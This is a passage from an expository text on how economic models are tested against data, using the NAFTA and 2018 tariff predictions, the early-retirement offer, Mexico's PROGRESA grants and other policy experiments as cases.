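Suppose ε is 5 and a model predicts that an agreement will lower the home share from 90 to 89.5 percent. The predicted gain is 0.11 percent. If the share actually falls to 88 percent, the formula gives a gain of 0.45 percent. A model that underestimates the increase in trade will therefore underestimate the gain too.

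Kehoe and colleagues think standard models probably underestimate the gains from real trade agreements, because trade between the NAFTA countries grew on average 27 percent more than it would have if little-traded products had grown only as fast as the rest. But their argument relies on the same family of models and doesn't address who gains. In 1993, the Sobarzo model would have led a worker in a Mexican tobacco factory to expect tobacco imports to fall by 12 percent relative to GDP, when they were about to rise almost sevenfold.

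## Separating a policy's effect from other changes

The previous section compared the predicted effects of tariff cuts with the total change in trade over the following years, which also reflects oil prices, foreign growth and other influences. An economist forecasting an industry's exports has to be right about the tariff and all of these, but one predicting the policy's effect only has to be right about the difference the tariff makes. A port authority planning a new terminal needs the forecast, while a government deciding whether to sign a trade agreement needs the policy effect, because the other changes will come whether it signs or not.

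Adão and colleagues built a method for testing predicted policy effects that starts by splitting every observed change into two parts:

observed change (Δy) = policy effect (Δx*) + effect of all other shocks (Δη*).

In the coffee town, sales fell by 30 cups because the tax removed 60 and higher incomes added 30. The equation holds by definition, but an analyst can observe only its left-hand side. The model supplies a prediction, Δx, of the policy effect, and the gap between observation and prediction is

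Δy − Δx = (Δx* − Δx) + Δη*.

The term in brackets is the model's error. When economists compare predictions directly with the data, they in effect count the whole gap between the two as error. Modelers who add free parameters until the model matches every year attribute the whole gap to other shocks.

### Why a correct model can correlate poorly with the data

Suppose a model predicts the policy effect in every industry exactly, and the other shocks are unrelated to those effects. The covariance between observed and predicted changes is then just var(Δx), because the other shocks add nothing to it. The variance of the observed changes is larger, at var(Δx) + var(Δη*). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

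correlation = var(Δx) / √(var(Δx) × [var(Δx) + var(Δη*)]) = (1 + var(Δη*)/var(Δx))^(−1/2).

If the other shocks have the same variance as the policy effects, this perfect model's predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the data. The correlation falls to 0.5 if the shocks have three times the variance of the policy effects, and to 0.1 if they have 99 times.

The near-zero correlations for NAFTA and later agreements could therefore mean that the models got the effects of the tariffs wrong, or that the tariffs had little to do with which industries grew. The benchmark based on little-traded products can't show which explanation is right, because it forecasts growth from any cause. Either way, the models were of little use for predicting which industries would grow.

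Two other common measures have the same weakness. The R-squared of a regression of actual on predicted changes is the square of their correlation. The mean squared error of a perfect model equals the variance of the other shocks, so it can be large. The slope of the regression is a better measure. If the other shocks are unrelated to the predictions, a correct model has a slope of 1 on average, however large those shocks are. Large shocks only make the slope less precise. The method of Adão and colleagues generalizes the slope test.

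### The test, step by step

Suppose a government raises its tariffs on wine and cheese by one percentage point and cuts those on shoes and lamps by one point. A model predicts that each extra point of tariff lowers imports by 2 percent. The table gives percentage changes in imports, including the effects of other shocks, which the analyst can't see.

| | Wine | Cheese | Shoes | Lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
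| Tariff change (z) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Predicted effect | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other shocks | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Observed change if the model is right | 3 | −7 | 7 | −3 |
| Observed change if the true effect is twice the prediction | 1 | −9 | 9 | −1 |

The analyst proceeds in four steps.

1. Choose an instrument z. Here the tariff changes themselves will do, because they are unrelated to the other shocks.
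2. Subtract the predicted effect from the observed change for each product. If the model is right, only the other shocks remain.
3. Multiply each remainder by z and take the average. This is the test statistic, β = average of z × (Δy − Δx).
4. Compare β with its standard error. If the model is right, the remainders are unrelated to z, so β should be close to zero.

If the model is right, the remainders are 5, −5, 5 and −5, β is (5 − 5 − 5 + 5)/4 = 0, and the correlation between predicted and observed changes is 0.37. If the true effect is twice the prediction, the remainders are 3, −7, 7 and −3, and β is (3 − 7 − 7 + 3)/4 = −2. But the correlation rises to 0.62, because the larger policy effect accounts for more of the variation in the observed changes. A higher correlation therefore doesn't show that the model predicts the size of the policy's effect more accurately.

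The value of β also shows how wrong the model is. β equals the average of z times the predicted effect, which is −2 here, multiplied by (slope − 1). The slope is the one from a regression of actual on predicted changes that uses only the variation in z. Since β is −2, the slope is 2, so the actual effects are twice the predicted ones.

Four products are too few to establish this, because the standard error of β in the second case is about 2.7, so a β of −2 could easily arise by chance. With 400 products in the same pattern, β would still be −2, but its standard error would fall to 0.27 and the test would clearly reject the model. The correlation would be 0.62 with any number of products in that pattern.

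### From four products to a whole economy

A tariff on steel also affects the price of cars. Adão and colleagues therefore give each outcome its own instrument, a sum of all the tariff changes, each weighted by the effect the model predicts it will have on that outcome.

A model can be tested with an instrument built from the same model, without circularity, if the tariff changes are independent of the other shocks and the weights depend only on facts from before the policy change. Any weighted sum of the tariff changes is then also independent of the other shocks, so a correct model gives a β of zero on average, whatever the weights. Poor weights do make it harder to detect a wrong model.

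Donaldson argues in *Estimating the Effects of Globalization* that even though there is only one American economy to observe, economists can run statistical tests using its thousands of products, as long as the standard errors allow for the links among them. The method accounts for these links by treating the tariff changes as the source of randomness, so it needs many independent tariff changes, with no small group dominating the result.

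The same reasoning applies to models that match the data exactly, such as the two versions of the shoe model, which explained the same imports by opposite changes in taste. Data on one product can't show which version is right. But suppose the government cuts tariffs on 200 products by different amounts. If 2 is too low, tastes will appear to have moved toward foreign goods most where tariffs fell most. If 8 is too high, tastes will appear to have moved toward foreign goods least where tariffs fell most. Neither pattern should appear if the government set its tariffs without regard to changes in taste.

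The test is less exposed to Kydland and Prescott's objection that enough data will reject any model, because it evaluates only the predicted policy effects on certain outcomes. A model with false assumptions can still pass, but with enough data a trivial error can make a model fail, so the size of β matters as well as its statistical significance. With suitable weights, β estimates the average error in the quantity the economist cares about, such as national welfare. This interpretation holds only if the true effect on each outcome is a fixed multiple of the predicted one, whichever tariffs the government chooses.

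### Power and mechanical fit

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a wrong model, so a test with low power is not severe in Mayo's sense. Donaldson gives three reasons for low power. First, the instrument may be unrelated to the predicted effects, which is why the weights come from the model. Second, the other shocks may be so large that β is imprecise, though controlling for some of their causes helps. Third, the modeler may already have used the same variation to estimate the model.

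This last problem is called mechanical fit. An analyst might estimate the response of imports from the four products above by choosing the number that makes the average of z × (Δy − Δx) zero. The estimate will be −4 percent per point, and the test will then give a β of exactly zero, even if the model is wrong in other ways.

Economists often have only one policy episode to work with, so banning all reuse of the data would prevent many tests. Adão and colleagues reuse the tariff changes for a different comparison. They also measure how much estimation and testing overlap, using the share of the variation in β that the estimation conditions explain. If that share is near 1, the model could hardly fail the test.

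They checked how much this matters with a computer simulation in which imports respond to tariffs ten times as strongly as the model allows. They compared two versions of the test, one using an instrument close to the one used for estimation and the other using their preferred instrument. When the elasticity of import demand comes from other studies, both versions reject the model about half the time. When the elasticity is estimated from the tariff changes, the model's average error in predicting welfare stays about the same. The preferred version still rejects the model about as often, but the version close to the estimation loses most of its power. The overlap is 0.01 for the preferred version and 0.83 for the other. A researcher using the weaker version might believe that better estimation had fixed the model, when it had only made the test less able to detect the error.

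Other simulations showed the same pattern as the four-product example. Adão and colleagues created 1,500 artificial economies for each case, with random tariff changes and other random shocks. When the model was right, the test rejected it in about 5 percent of the economies, as a test at the 5 percent level should, however large the other shocks were. But the correlation between predicted and observed changes fell steeply as those shocks grew. They then gave the model a wrong assumption about how much of an announced tariff importers actually pay. The test rejected the model more often as the model's error in predicting welfare grew. The correlation, however, improved when the true tariffs were larger than the model assumed.

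The choice of weights made a large difference. A simpler instrument, which linked each outcome only to the tariff on that product, also rejected wrong models, though less often than the preferred one. Its average β was negatively related to the true error in welfare, so it would have been a badly misleading estimate of that error. The β from the preferred instrument matched the true error on average, except when the mistake was in one of the model's elasticities. Even then, the test usually rejected the model more often as the error in welfare grew.

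### The 2018 tariffs

In 2018 the United States raised its average tariff from 2.6 to 16.6 percent on 12,043 products, which made up 12.7 percent of its imports. China, the European Union and others retaliated with tariffs on $127 billion of American exports. In *The Return to Protectionism*, Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues (2020) estimated the short-run effects by comparing imports of the same product from countries that did and did not face the new tariffs. They found that sellers in the targeted countries had not cut their prices relative to sellers elsewhere. American buyers therefore paid the full tariff, at a cost of $51 billion, or 0.27 percent of GDP.

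A comparison like this can't detect an effect that is common to all products. For example, if the tariffs raised American wages, they may have raised the prices of all American exports. Economists call this problem the "missing intercept", and Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) explain in *Tariffs in 2025* that it also affects estimates of the much larger tariffs of 2025. To include such effects, Fajgelbaum and colleagues put their estimates into a general equilibrium model. In the model, domestic producers gained $9.4 billion, and tariff revenue offset most of the buyers' remaining loss. The net loss was $7.2 billion, or 0.04 percent of GDP, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

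Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019), in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare*, used a simpler method that covers only the market for imports, and put the 2018 loss at about $8.2 billion. This is close to the $7.2 billion figure, but Adão and colleagues point out that it counts only the cost of the American tariffs, while the $7.2 billion includes foreign retaliation. Without retaliation, the general equilibrium model gives a gain of $0.5 billion, because American wages rise relative to foreign ones.

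Adão and colleagues tested the model's predictions for 24,193 outcomes: the prices of American exports, the prices of imports including the tariff, and tariff revenue. In the model, changes in these three determine the change in national welfare. The instrument's variation came from the tariff changes.

The correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.04. By the formula above, even a model that predicted the policy effects perfectly would produce such a correlation if the other shocks had several hundred times the variance of those effects. So the model was useless for forecasting the prices and revenues of individual products, but the low correlation does not show that it was wrong about the effects of the tariffs. The table gives the results of the instrument-based test. The first two columns show how strongly observed and predicted changes moved with the instrument, and β is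 the difference between them.

| Outcomes | Observed | Predicted | β | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Export prices | 1.14 | 1.21 | −0.07 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Import prices | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.08 | below 0.01 |
| Tariff revenue | 1.14 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.21 | below 0.01 |

The test of all outcomes together did not reject the model. This was not a mechanical result of fitting the model, since the estimation explained less than 0.01 percent of the variation in β. The point estimate implies that welfare is on average 0.15 percent of GDP higher than the model predicts. Adão and colleagues warn against adding this to the predicted loss of 0.04 percent to get a gain of 0.11 percent, because the 0.15 is an average over all the tariff changes that might have happened, and the error for the actual ones could be different.

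They describe an error of 0.15 percent of GDP as small. It is small in absolute terms but almost four times the predicted loss. With a standard error of 0.23, the test would miss an error ten times the predicted loss more than half the time. The result is compatible with the model, but also with models in which the trade war cost several times as much or benefited the country.

The test did reject the model's predictions for import prices and tariff revenue, which both moved with the instrument 2.5 to just over 3 times as strongly as predicted. These errors partly cancel in national welfare, because higher import prices hurt buyers while higher revenue helps the government. Weighted by the number of outcomes, import prices contribute −0.13 to the overall β, tariff revenue 0.29 and export prices −0.02, for a total of about 0.15.

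Export prices make up less than a quarter of the outcomes but seem to account for most of the uncertainty in the overall result. The model predicts the same change for all export prices within a broad sector, so there is little variation to test. It therefore passed the overall test in good part because the export data are noisy and its errors offset each other. A finance ministry interested only in the national total might accept that, but the model would have misled an importer who used it to predict prices.

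### Which other models would have passed?

Adão and colleagues also changed three of the model's elasticities, one at a time, and repeated the test.

- **Foreign demand for American goods.** The test was good at rejecting alternatives to the estimated elasticity of 1.04.
- **Substitution between countries that supply the same product.** The test rejected none of the alternatives to the estimate of 2.53, but this matters little because the predicted welfare hardly depends on this elasticity.
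- **The response of foreign sellers' prices.** The original model assumes that foreign sellers charge the same price however much they sell. The test rejected some alternatives in which they cut their prices when they sell less, but not all of them.

The last of these leaves the most doubt about welfare. Foreign sellers who cut their prices bear part of the tariff, which benefits the United States. One version that passed the test gave an average welfare change 0.09 percent of GDP higher, a difference more than twice the original loss. The test narrowed the range of believable models but did not settle whether the country lost or gained.

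Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2021), in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space*, got a clearer result from a related test of another trade shock, the effect of growing Chinese exports on American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. They checked whether an extra point of predicted change in wages or employment went with an extra point of actual change. Several standard calibrations failed because they predicted much smaller differences between regions than actually occurred. Their own estimated version passed, including for the mix of employment across sectors, which they had not used in estimation. It implied a loss of 3.4 to 4.8 million jobs, about ten times the loss implied by an influential earlier model. Tests of this kind can therefore reject models that economists use, at least when the shock is large and its effects differ a lot from place to place.

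### When the instrument fails

The method depends on an instrument that is unrelated to the other shocks, but governments don't choose tariffs at random. One American law, for example, lets the president protect an industry when a surge of imports has seriously injured it. The Trump administration used that law for its 2018 tariffs on washing machines and solar panels.

Suppose the government in the four-product example had raised tariffs where imports were already growing, so that the other shocks were 5, −1, 1 and −5. A correct model would have a β of 2 and fail the test. The model that predicts half the true effect would have remainders of 3, −3, 3 and −3 and a β of 0, so it would pass.

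There is fairly good evidence that the 2018 tariffs are a valid instrument for estimation. Fajgelbaum and colleagues found no sign that earlier trends or anticipation of the tariffs explained their results. Amiti and colleagues found that import prices stayed fairly flat for products without new tariffs, and that prices in four of the six waves of tariffs showed no trend beforehand. The exceptions were the first wave, which covered washing machines and solar panels, and the fifth, which covered some Chinese goods. Importers also rushed to buy washing machines and solar panels before the tariffs began.

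The test requires stronger assumptions than the original estimation did. The estimates of how buyers switch between countries compared suppliers of the same product in the same month, so a rise in demand for steel from all countries could not distort them. The test also compares different products and sectors, because it is meant to check effects that spread through the economy. A steel boom that coincided with steel tariffs could therefore affect β. Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that the tariffs favored sectors concentrated in politically competitive counties. This does not bias the test if those sectors would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest, but nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the tariffs.

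### Errors that the test can't see

Even with a valid instrument, the test can't detect errors that are unrelated to the instrument. Suppose the tariffs in the example also made people poorer, and this lowered imports of all four products by 3 percent. A model that ignores the loss of income is wrong by 3 points for every product. But z averages zero, so subtracting 3 from every remainder leaves β unchanged, and the model passes the test.

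This limit is a problem because effects common to all products are a main reason for using a general equilibrium model. The instrument for the 2018 tariffs captures some indirect effects, since the model predicts that a steel tariff affects some products more than others. But the analysis also controls for the kind of outcome, so an error that is the same for all export prices, or the same for all import prices, does not affect β.

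The test also assumes that the formula for converting prices and revenue into welfare is correct. The model of the 2018 tariffs counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, and assumes that no other taxes or market power distort the American economy. If large American steel companies were already restricting output to keep prices high, a tariff that changed how much they sold would affect welfare in a way the formula leaves out. The model could then predict every price and all the revenue correctly, pass the test with a β of exactly zero, and still be wrong about whether the tariffs made the country poorer.

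## Models of individual choice tested on pension offers and experiments

The test of the 2018 tariffs could not detect an error that was the same for every product, because the whole country faced the tariffs at once. A policy that reaches only some people is easier to study. If those people are chosen at random, the rest show what would have happened to them without the policy, and the difference in average outcomes between the two groups estimates the policy's whole effect on those who got it.

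David Wise used this idea to test a model in 1985. An experiment had offered a rent subsidy to some low-income families, picked at random, and nothing to a control group. Wise fitted a model of housing demand to the control families alone, predicted how the subsidy would change the other families' housing, and compared the prediction with the effect measured in the experiment. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2023), a review of studies that combine experiments with structural models, Todd and Wolpin say that they know of no earlier test like Wise's and that other researchers did not take up the idea for decades.

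The random draw gives both groups the same mix of tastes and circumstances on average, including those that nobody recorded. If the forecast misses by more than chance allows, the model is therefore at fault rather than the comparison. Without a random draw, the measured effect itself can be doubtful. In 1986 Robert LaLonde replaced the control group of a job training experiment with people from national surveys and tried several standard ways of adjusting for the differences. The resulting estimates varied widely and were often far from the experiment's.

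### An early-retirement offer

*Three Models of Retirement* (Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise, 1992) reports a later test, without random assignment, based on an unexpected retirement offer. The study covered 993 male office workers aged 50 or over at a large American company. In 1982 the company temporarily offered most men over 55 a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired that year. Lumsdaine and colleagues fitted three models to the men's decisions in 1980 and used them to predict how many of the 800 still at the company would leave in 1982.

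In the option-value model, a man works out what it would be worth to retire at each age up to 70, given his pay, his pension and his Social Security benefits:

value of retiring at a given age = Σ βⁿ × (pay)^γ over the working years + Σ βⁿ × (k × benefits)^γ over the retired years.

The number of years from now is n, and the model also gives less weight to years he may not live to see. He keeps working if retiring at the best future date is worth more to him than retiring today. The estimates imply that a dollar next year is worth about 90 cents today (β = 0.895), and that a dollar of benefits received without working is worth $1.48 of pay (k = 1.48).

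The second model uses dynamic programming, which also counts the value of the man's ability to change his mind. Suppose retiring next year and retiring the year after are each equally likely to be worth $90,000 or $110,000, independently of each other, and he will learn both figures next year. Each date is worth $100,000 on average, so under the option-value rule he retires now if doing so is worth more than $100,000. But if he waits, he can pick the better date, which will be worth $110,000 unless both are worth $90,000. Waiting is worth 0.75 × $110,000 + 0.25 × $90,000, or $105,000, on average. Under dynamic programming he therefore retires now only if doing so is worth more than $105,000.

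The third model, a probit, uses a person's circumstances to estimate the probability that he will leave this year, without modeling his plans. The logits that Keane and Wolpin tested also estimate probabilities from circumstances. Lumsdaine and colleagues tried ten versions of the probit with different circumstances, such as age, next year's pay, and the change in the value of his pension if he worked one more year.

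The table gives the percentage of 50-year-olds who would have left by a certain age if each year's departure rates had applied to them throughout. The dynamic programming column shows one of two versions of the model, which assume different distributions of chance influences.

| Left by age | Actual, 1981 | Actual, 1982 | Option value, 1982 | Dynamic programming, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
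| 58 | 27.6 | 38.2 | 63.5 | 69.6 |
| 60 | 36.6 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| 62 | 61.7 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 99.0 |

Both models predicted a surge in departures but overestimated it among men in their late fifties. The option-value model predicted that 29.9 percent of the 58-year-olds would leave, and 17.5 percent did. Of the few men still there at 65, it predicted that 45 percent would leave, and 90 percent did. It had also underestimated departures at 65 in 1980, so the bonus was not the reason. Lumsdaine and colleagues attributed the error to a habit of retiring at 65 that is unrelated to pay or benefits. They later considered another explanation, that Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, starts at that age.

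### Why the probit failed

The next table shows how far each model's departure rates by age were from the actual rates, as measured by a chi-squared statistic. A lower value means a closer match.

| Model | Error in 1980 (used for fitting) | Error in 1982 (with the bonus) |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, first version | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, second version | 40.7 | 25.0 |
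| Probit with pay, benefits and next year's change in benefits | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Probit with age and a ready-made option value | 35.5 | 108.2 |

A researcher choosing a model by its fit to the 1980 data would have picked a probit. The probit that included age fitted well because older men retire more, but a bonus doesn't change anyone's age, so that model predicted almost no response. Among the probits without age, the one that best fitted the 1980 data greatly overpredicted departures.

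Lumsdaine and colleagues blame the second failure on the probit's short horizon. Pension aside, suppose a man of 58 earns $30,000 a year and would get a $30,000 bonus for leaving now. If he looks only one year ahead, another year's pay only equals the bonus, so he might as well leave. If he looks ahead to 62, he compares $120,000 of pay with the same $30,000 and stays.

The option-value model, the simpler of the two forward-looking rules, did about as well as dynamic programming. Lumsdaine and colleagues thought the option-value model was slightly better for 1982, though their chi-squared figures were slightly better for dynamic programming. They had suspected from the start that a more complex rule might describe people less well, because few people could do the calculations. The similar results don't prove this, since the models also differ in how they treat a man's unexplained liking for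 work. The option-value model lets it persist from year to year, while the dynamic programming models mostly treat it as a new random draw each year.

Fitting probably also hid some of the difference between the rules. Dynamic programming puts a higher value on waiting, so the fitted models explain why so many men left in 1980 by valuing benefits more highly relative to pay. A dollar of benefits is worth $1.88 or $2.98 of pay in the two dynamic programming models, compared with $1.48 in the option-value model.

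All three models had passed the bonus test, but their predictions differed when Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated another reform, which would end Social Security payments before age 65. The predicted share of 62-year-olds who retire fell from 26 to 22 percent in the option-value model, from 24 to 21 percent in one dynamic programming model, and from 27 to 18 percent in the other. Lumsdaine and colleagues also re-estimated one model as if the company had no pension plan, as researchers without company records had to do. The predicted share then fell from 29 to 8 percent, because the estimated effect of Social Security included the pension's influence.

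The comparison with 1981 is less secure than one based on random assignment, but departure rates typically doubled in 1982 compared with the years before and after, so the bonus was almost certainly the cause. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only one company. *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement* (Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise, 1994) reports that Ausink made a similar comparison in 1991 with people leaving the military, and that the option-value model did noticeably better than dynamic programming there.

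### Mexico's school grants

The study that revived Wise's approach used an experiment in rural Mexico. In 1997 the government started PROGRESA, a program that paid poor mothers if their children attended at least 85 percent of school days. The monthly grant initially rose from 70 pesos in third grade to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in ninth, and the program's benefits were a fifth to a quarter of family income. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start the program and made the other 186 wait about two years.

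Todd and Wolpin built a dynamic programming model in which a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child goes to school, works for pay (from age 12) or stays at home. They estimated it only on families who had received no grant, which were those in the control villages and those in the other villages before the payments began. They excluded households that sold crops.

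Because school was already free, Todd and Wolpin had to infer the effect of the grants from differences in children's wages, as the first section explained. In their simplest illustration, a family sends its child to school if

w < a + e,

where w is the wage the child could earn, a is the average value that families put on schooling, and e is how far this family differs from the average. A grant of g changes the condition to w − g < a + e, which is what a wage cut of g would do. Suppose 60 percent of children attend school where a child can earn 500 pesos a month and 70 percent where a child can earn 300. A grant of 200 pesos should then raise attendance in the first group of villages from 60 to 70 percent.

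The argument holds only if wages vary for reasons unrelated to how much families value school. In the full model, the distance to the nearest city affects wages but not the value of having a child at home, which helps meet this condition.

For girls aged 12 to 15, the experimental estimates of the grants' effect ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted 10.1 points for girls in the program villages and slightly less than 7.9 for those in the control villages. It predicted about as large an effect for boys as for girls, but the experimental estimates for boys were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

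The boys' result shows that a model can predict a level accurately and still get the effect wrong. The model's prediction for boys' attendance with the grants was within a point of the actual figure, about 76 percent. But its predictions for children without grants tended to be a few points too low, which helps explain why it overestimated the effect. The experimental estimate may also be part of the problem, because the test group had only 262 boys. In the full experiment, which included families with land, the effect on boys was about as large as the effect on girls.

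Todd and Wolpin also tried the simpler method from the first section, which needs no formula for tastes. For each family, they looked up school attendance in control families whose income was higher, and whose children's wages were lower, by the amount of the grant. The table gives the effects on enrollment in percentage points.

| | Age | Experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 12–13 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
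| Boys | 14–15 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Boys | 12–15 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Girls | 12–13 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Girls | 14–15 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Girls | 12–15 | 11.3 | 8.9 |

The predictions for girls were somewhat low but in the right order. The overall figure for boys was close only because two large errors cancelled out. Each age group had only about 200 control children, so chance alone could move these numbers by several points.

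The method also assumes that every child who isn't at school works for a wage. If children can stay at home, the effect of a lower wage is a poor guide to the effect of a grant, because some children who stop working will stay at home instead of going to school. Among the 15-year-old girls in Todd and Wolpin's data, 40 percent were at school, 16 percent worked for pay and 44 percent did neither. The full model can include the option of staying at home, but only by assuming a particular formula for families' preferences.

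### Is a grant worth more than a wage?

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, used the same experiment differently, fitting a model of schooling to boys aged 10 to 16 in both the program and control villages. Using both groups let them estimate the effects of the grant and the wage separately. The grant's coefficient was about four times the wage's, and a statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the two were equal. A wage cut about as large as the average grant would raise attendance by only about 2 percent, while in the experiment the grant raised it by 5 percentage points.

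They then fitted a version to the control villages alone, treating the grant as a wage cut, and it predicted an effect of 3.1 points. The version fitted to all the villages gave 4.7, but it had already used the experiment's results, so this is accommodation, not a successful forecast. The program also drew children out of work, which raised children's wages by about 6 percent. The version fitted to the control villages did even worse once they allowed for this.

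Why might a peso of grant do more than a peso of wages? Attanasio and colleagues suggest that a family may get less out of its money when the child is working. If other income is Y, the family's welfare is Y + g with the child at school and θ(Y + w) minus some dislike of child labor with the child at work. The advantage of school is then

(1 − θ)Y + g − θw + the dislike of child labor.

If θ is less than 1, the grant has a larger effect than an equal cut in the wage.

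This weakens Todd and Wolpin's method less than it seems to. They represent the grant as a wage cut of g together with a rise in income of g. In the formula, the wage cut adds θg to the advantage of school and the extra income adds (1 − θ)g, for a total of g whatever θ is. Attanasio and colleagues could not check this with their own model because it includes the parents' education and an indicator for poverty but not the family's income. In their review, Todd and Wolpin make the related reply that the rival model does not fully specify the family's budget. It therefore fits the data just as well as a model in which the program has no special effect on families' welfare, so estimating it did not strictly require the program villages.

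But this explanation alone is not convincing for a ratio as large as four. It would require θ to be a quarter, which would mean that a peso of ordinary income raises schooling three-quarters as much as a peso of grant. In Todd and Wolpin's model, a cash payment with no attendance rule raises schooling only about a fifth as much as the grants do, at roughly ten times the cost.

Attanasio and colleagues also point out that the program pays the mother, while nobody knows who keeps a child's wage. If mothers spend more on schooling, no combination of wages and family income is equivalent to the grant. Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) found some evidence that the recipient matters when they studied urban families in the same program. A standard model of household spending predicted that the payments would lower the share of the budget spent on food, but the share rose. The model's parameters were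 stable only for households headed by single women, where the grant had not shifted money between spouses.

Another possibility is that families do treat all money alike and the estimated wage effect is too small. Economists observe wages only for children who work, so Attanasio and colleagues estimated the other children's wages, largely from what adult farm workers earn in each village. They assume that villages with high wages do not also have a stronger taste for schooling, and they note that Todd and Wolpin's study relies on the same assumption. If it is false, the estimated wage effect is a misleading guide to the grant's effect, however families treat money.

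Attanasio and colleagues suggest that Todd and Wolpin's forecast for boys may have failed because the model treated grants like wages. But that assumption should make a model underestimate the grant's effect, and Todd and Wolpin's full model overestimated it for boys.

So Todd and Wolpin's assumption remains in doubt, and the wage may be a usable guide for some groups and not others. A World Bank comparison by Leite, Narayan and Skoufias (2015) is more encouraging. Their model is much simpler, and families in it don't look ahead. They decide separately for each child whether the child will only attend school, combine school with work, or leave school to work or stay at home. The three economists compared the model's predictions with experimental results from PROGRESA and from a program in Ecuador that paid families $15 a month if their children attended school and had health checks. In their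 review, Todd and Wolpin call the forecasts reliable. But according to the review's text, the three economists estimated the model on both the treatment and control groups, while according to its summary table, they used only the control group. The predictions were truly out-of-sample only if the table is right.

### Testing the model or estimating it

Economists with data from an experiment must decide whether to use the treated group to estimate their model or to test it. Attanasio and colleagues favor estimation. Variation created by a lottery is the most trustworthy kind, and they think it wasteful to ignore it and estimate families' responses from differences in village wages. They could not have found that families respond differently to the grant than to the wage if they had left out the program villages.

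Economists also can't estimate some parameters without data on treated people. Suppose a government tests a welfare benefit and some eligible women refuse it because they feel ashamed to claim. The control group gets no offer, so its data can't show how many women would refuse. An economist who fits a model to the control group has to guess the refusal rate, and will predict too many claims if the guess is too low.

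Holding out one group guards against accommodation, in which researchers adjust a model to match data they have already seen. Attanasio and colleagues' model gave 4.7 points against an actual 5, which suggests that it is flexible enough to match the result, but the match would have been much more impressive if they had never seen data from the program villages. Todd and Wolpin's errors for boys are informative because they had not fitted their model to the boys who received grants.

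The held-out group can also be the one without the policy. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied an experiment in India that paid teachers in 60 of 120 schools according to their attendance, which the teachers proved with time-stamped photographs. Those teachers earned a bonus for each day above 20 a month and lost pay for each day below it. Duflo and colleagues estimated their model using data from these teachers, then predicted the attendance of teachers on flat pay. The forecast was accurate, so they concluded that the cameras had little effect beyond that of the pay. If the cameras had frightened teachers into coming to work, the researchers would have wrongly attributed that attendance to the pay scheme, and their forecast for teachers on flat pay would have been off.

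When an experiment has three groups, economists can estimate a model on two and test it on the third. A housing experiment in American cities used a lottery to assign families to rent vouchers they could use anywhere, vouchers they at first had to use in areas with little poverty, or a control group without vouchers. Galiani, Murphy and Pantano (2015) fitted a model of where families choose to live to the Boston families in the restricted-voucher and control groups. The lottery had changed rents for some of these families and not others, which provided reliable variation for estimating the model. When tested on the families with unrestricted vouchers, the model reproduced their moves well.

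Lise, Seitz and Smith (2015) calibrated a model of job search to the control group of a Canadian experiment that topped up the earnings of people who left welfare for full-time work. The model predicted the moves from welfare to work very well in British Columbia but predicted too many in New Brunswick. Choi (2018) fitted several models of work and welfare to a control group in Minnesota, and some fitted very well. When the state let working women keep more of their benefits, hours of work fell substantially, but the models predicted a small fall or a rise.

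Todd and Wolpin note in their review that a researcher can fit a model to one group, test it against the other, and then re-estimate it on both. Lise and colleagues did this, and the parameters changed for New Brunswick, where the forecast had failed, but not for British Columbia. The final model uses all the information in the experiment, and readers know how an earlier version performed, but the re-estimated version has not itself been tested.

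The order helps only if the modeler doesn't know the second group's results. Other researchers had published estimates of PROGRESA's effects by 2000, two years before the first version of Todd and Wolpin's study, so the study raises the same question of trust as Keane and Wolpin's use of the Texas data. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016) gave an example in which a policy maker hires modelers who want to look good. The policy maker did best by giving them only the treated group or only the control group, half of all the data, and withholding the rest. A government that runs an experiment could do the same by publishing the control group's records first, and the treated group's only after the modelers had filed their predictions.

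## Finding which assumption failed: rail travel, school choice and mergers

Todd and Wolpin's model overestimated the effect of Mexico's school grants on boys. We can't tell from the size of the error whether the fault lay in the formula for families' tastes, the estimated wages, or the experimental result itself, which came from only 262 boys.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem, which philosophers call the Duhem problem, in 1906. Nobody can derive a prediction from a single hypothesis. A physicist who tests a theory of light also assumes that the lenses and clocks work. If a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions imply a result that doesn't occur, the physicist can conclude only that at least one of them is false.

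An economic forecast depends on the model's mechanism, its parameters and its auxiliary inputs, which the model takes as given, such as future incomes or the number of people who will face the policy. The coffee town's sales forecast, for example, was wrong only because incomes rose. An accurate forecast is no easier to interpret, because two errors can cancel each other out.

Duhem thought that logic could not show which assumption had failed and that scientists had to rely on good sense. Economists can often do a little better if they have kept a forecast and its inputs. They can replace one input with its actual value, run the model again and see how much of the error disappears.

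### San Francisco's new railway

In the early 1970s the San Francisco area was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Transport planners mostly used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones increases with their size and decreases with the travel time between them. Daniel McFadden, then an economist at Berkeley, recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002) that these models could hardly predict the effect of a new kind of transport. He proposed modeling each traveler's choice instead, and chose BART as the test.

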